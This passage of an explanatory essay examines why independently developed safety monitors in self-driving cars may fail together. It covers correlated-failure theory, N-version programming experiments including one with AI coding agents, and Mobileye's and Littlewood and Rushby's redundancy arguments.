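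2. Monitor B does the same.
3. The monitors fail independently.
4. Both therefore miss the same hazard at most once in 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, encounters.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) multiplies the failure probabilities of a car's two sensing channels. If each fails with probability p, both fail at once with probability p².

The saving would be large, because showing a miss rate of 10⁻⁶ directly takes almost 3 million encounters. For the running example's limit of 10⁻⁴, two monitors that each miss 1 in 100 would be enough, and 299 encounters could test both.

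The separate tests need only a small correction. For 95% confidence in both bounds together, the team needs 97.5% confidence in each, which raises the number of encounters in each test from 2,995 to 3,688. The serious problem is that the monitors may not be independent, and even if neither misses a hazard in its own test, the results provide no evidence about whether they would miss the same hazards.

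### How hard hazards break the multiplication

Suppose 1% of hazards are hard, perhaps because of dense fog. Each monitor misses a tenth of the hard hazards and none of the others, so its miss rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³. On any single hazard the monitors are independent, so they both miss a hard one with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Their joint miss rate is then

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

This is 100 times the 10⁻⁶ that multiplying the monitors' average miss rates gives. If A misses a hazard, the hazard must be a hard one, so B has a 10% chance of missing it too, rather than its average of 0.1%.

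In the next table, each monitor's miss rate stays at 10⁻³, but the misses fall on a smaller and smaller share of the hazards.

| Share of hazards that are hard | Chance that each monitor misses a hard one | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 10% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.2% | 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10⁻³ |

Separate tests can't tell these five pairs apart. In the last row, the second monitor adds nothing.

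Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general rule for programs that different people write to the same specification. They define the difficulty of an input as the share of all such programs that would fail on it. If two programs come from this population at random, the probability that both fail on a random input is

(average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

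The failures are independent only if practically every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications. They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

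Two monitors of different kinds can find different hazards difficult. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the two difficulties rise and fall together:

joint miss rate = m(A) × m(B) + covariance of the two difficulties

In the example with 1% hard hazards, the product is 10⁻⁶ and the covariance is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the covariance, which the simple argument leaves out, accounts for 99% of the joint misses.

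The covariance can also be zero or negative. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) points out that if one channel finds all demands equally difficult, the two fail independently, however difficulty varies for the other. If a camera monitor misses hazards only at night and a radar monitor misses them only by day, they never miss the same one. This is the reason to build the two monitors on different principles.

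Adding a second monitor can't increase the number of missed hazards, but it adds false alarms. Braking whenever any one of three sensors signals a hazard triples the unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025).

### Programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence problem, working from the same specification and without discussing their work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

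Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 inputs with shared failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Several forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. One program with that fault failed 37 times, and another failed 231 times, including all 37 times the first did. Programs from one university also shared failures with programs from the other, so a common teacher doesn't explain the overlap.

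Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other programs and does not mean that redundant software is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse these critics of misstating it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they used the circle through all three, which can be larger.

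Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote, which goes wrong only if at least two of the three fail. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, or about a third as many. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed only about 0.3 times in a million inputs, a more than 1,000-fold reduction.

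Programs written from one specification may resemble each other more than a camera monitor and a radar monitor do, so these ratios don't apply to a car. But they show that developing systems separately is not evidence that they fail independently.

### Testing for independence

A team could try to measure the dependence directly. The joint miss rate is

m(A) × the share of A's misses that B also misses

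If A misses 1 hazard in 1,000, a joint miss rate of 10⁻⁴ requires B to miss at most 10% of the hazards that A misses. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 29 of A's misses, all of which B must catch. Collecting those 29 misses takes about 29,000 encounters, nearly as many as the 29,956 needed for the ordinary zero-miss test treating the pair as one monitor.

Making A more reliable doesn't change this. If A misses 1 in 5,000 hazards, B is allowed to miss half of those. Showing that B misses no more than half takes only five of A's misses, but each takes about 5,000 encounters to find. The team saves time only if it can find A's misses faster, perhaps by searching in simulation, and can show that they are typical of A's misses on the road.

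Butler and Finelli, whose 1993 paper also calculated the testing times for single programs, reached the same conclusion for redundant ones. In their example, three programs each run once per second and fail on one execution in a million, and the system fails if two of them fail together. If the failures are independent, the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

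They also show how a long test could wrongly suggest that programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independence predicts a system failure rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the true rate of joint failures is 10⁻⁷. The system would then fail hundreds of times as often as predicted, yet a century of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Experiments can refute independence when joint failures are common enough to see, but confirming it at very low rates would require the long tests that assuming independence was supposed to avoid.

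### Separating hazards by type

Bishop and colleagues offer a way to use partial knowledge. In the reactor system they studied, engineers could estimate one channel's failure probability for each of fewer than 20 types of demand, but knew only the average failure probability of the software in the other channel. In the worst case, all of the software's failures occur on the types of demand that the first channel is most likely to fail on.

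For monitors, this means that if B misses at most 10% of every type of hazard, the pair's miss rate is at most a tenth of A's. Testing B on 29 encounters without a miss can support the 10% limit for one type, so 20 types take 580 encounters. Adding the 2,995 for A gives 3,575 encounters for a joint limit of 10⁻⁴, about an eighth of the number needed for the direct test. Combining so many bounds may require more encounters than this.

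The calculation holds only if the monitors fail independently within each type. This was plausible for the reactor, because all demands of one type needed the same equipment to work, but fog is less uniform. If both monitors miss hazards only in the densest tenth of the fog, and B misses everything there, B meets its 10% limit but never catches a hazard that A has missed. The calculation would still show a tenfold improvement from using both.

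### Mobileye's argument for separate tests

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, bases much of its safety case for self-driving cars on redundancy. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) says that checking the company's sensing system without further assumptions would take more than a billion hours of driving, roughly what 3.3 million cars do in a year. Mobileye therefore develops subsystems separately, each with a different sensor technology, and combines them.

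Mobileye decided to build one car that can drive on cameras alone and another that can drive on radar and lidar alone. Its *True Redundancy* estimates that each subsystem needs tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions if the software merges all the sensor data first. In the calculation reported in Ars Technica's *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars* (2018), each subsystem has to make a sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, and 30,000 × 30,000 is about a billion.

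Mobileye's 2017 paper assumes only that the subsystems are "one side c-approximate independent", which means that the probability of a joint error is at most c times the product of their separate error probabilities. If c is 1, the product itself is the upper limit. In the example with 1% hard hazards, c is 100. The whole saving in testing depends on c, and measuring c requires measuring the joint error rate. For two monitors that each miss 1 in 1,000 hazards, showing that c is at most 100 means showing that they jointly miss at most 1 in 10,000, which again takes 29,956 encounters.

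The argument for a small c comes from physics. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, which don't affect cameras, although weather does. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but Mobileye expects it to cause different errors. The camera may miss a real object, while the lidar may pick up reflections from the fog and report an object that isn't there. This is a reasonable argument that joint misses are rarer than joint errors of any kind. But fog can also weaken the lidar's return from a real car, and the argument doesn't include an estimate of how often that happens at the same moment as a camera miss.

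*The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, a Mobileye opinion piece published by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, compares the subsystems to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket. It says the probability that both crash at once is very likely the product of their separate probabilities. That is plausible for software crashes, but not for failures with a shared cause, such as both phones falling into water.

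Multiplying hours also treats each hour as a separate trial in which both subsystems can fail. But a subsystem can miss a hazard only when there is one, which in the running example happens once per 100 hours. A subsystem that misses a hazard once in 30,000 hours therefore misses 1 encounter in 300. Even if two such subsystems are independent in every encounter, they both miss 1 encounter in 90,000, or one in 9 million hours. That is 100 times as often as the billion-hour figure implies.

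Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who warned about rare surprises, praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but doubted that radar and lidar would fail as independently as the paper assumes. He wanted someone to demonstrate that independence in practice. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, objected that the software that combines the subsystems can introduce its own errors. Testing each subsystem separately would not find those errors.

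Using two subsystems still has advantages. If the camera subsystem fails, the other may be able to stop the car, and Mobileye can retest one without repeating all the work on the other. But the hours each subsystem has driven are evidence only about that subsystem. To support a claim about the pair, Mobileye needs a record of the hazards that both missed.

### A channel that may have no faults

Multiplication is sometimes legitimate. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) takes an example from the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The plant's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, far too many for anyone to claim that it was faultless. The secondary system was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

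Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby multiply the probability that A fails on a random demand by the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The reasoning for a pair of monitors is short:

1. If B is perfect, the pair never misses a hazard.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it misses every hazard that A misses.
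3. The pair then misses a hazard only if A misses it and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B has a fault somewhere is a fixed fact about its design. It doesn't change from one hazard to the next, so it carries no information about whether A will miss this one.

The last step allows the multiplication:

P(both miss) ≤ P(A misses) × P(B is imperfect)

The covariance disappears because a hard hazard makes B more likely to miss, but no more likely to have a design fault. If A misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and there is a 10% probability that B has a design fault, the probability that both miss a random hazard is at most 1 in 10,000.

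The assessor's beliefs about the two channels can still be linked. If A fails in a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect B as well. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, treat this as a separate problem that the product doesn't solve. Littlewood and Rushby deal with it by adding a term C for causes that would defeat both channels, such as a shared sensor or a wrong requirement:

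P(both miss) ≤ C + P(A misses) × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C. In the running example, this leaves 9 × 10⁻⁵ for the product. With A at 10⁻³, the probability that B is imperfect can therefore be at most 9%.

The result is an average over the assessor's uncertainty, not a 95% upper bound. If B is imperfect, the pair may miss 1 hazard in 1,000, and every car with that design has the same fault. A manufacturer that accepts a 9% chance that B is imperfect therefore accepts up to a 9% chance that its whole fleet misses ten times as many hazards as the limit allows. To be 95% sure from this argument alone that the fleet meets the limit, the manufacturer would have to be at least 95% sure that B is perfect, and A's test would then hardly matter.

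Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, finds a further weakness in later methods that rely on one channel being possibly perfect. Some of these methods count only failures of the whole system, so they ignore a failure of the possibly perfect channel, B, whenever the other channel succeeds. This can make their results too optimistic. Separate records for each channel would reveal such a failure and show that B is not perfect.

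### Whether a learned monitor could qualify

Evidence that B is perfect has to come mainly from its design. Littlewood and Rushby mention a formal specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. A single failure disproves the claim, and the developer must then replace the channel entirely.

A monitor trained to recognise hazards in images is a very poor candidate, because such monitors miss hazards. Even if one had no recorded misses, a proof would need an exact definition of what a hazard looks like in pixels, and developers train a network because they can't write that definition. But a learned monitor can serve as channel A, which only needs a measured miss rate.

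Channel B could be a fixed rule, such as an alarm whenever a radar echo comes from closer than the car's stopping distance. Engineers may be able to prove that the code follows this rule. But Littlewood and Rushby's notion of perfection covers the whole design, including the radar. If some hazards return no echo, B is certainly imperfect, and the product is no lower than A's own probability of missing a hazard.

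The team can avoid this problem by claiming perfection only for hazards that return an echo and adding the contribution of the others separately. Only A can catch a hazard that returns no echo. If 1 hazard in 1,000 is of this kind, A must miss fewer than 1% of them to keep their contribution below 10⁻⁵. Showing this takes 299 such encounters without a miss. Waiting for those on the road would take about 30 million hours, so the team would have to stage them.
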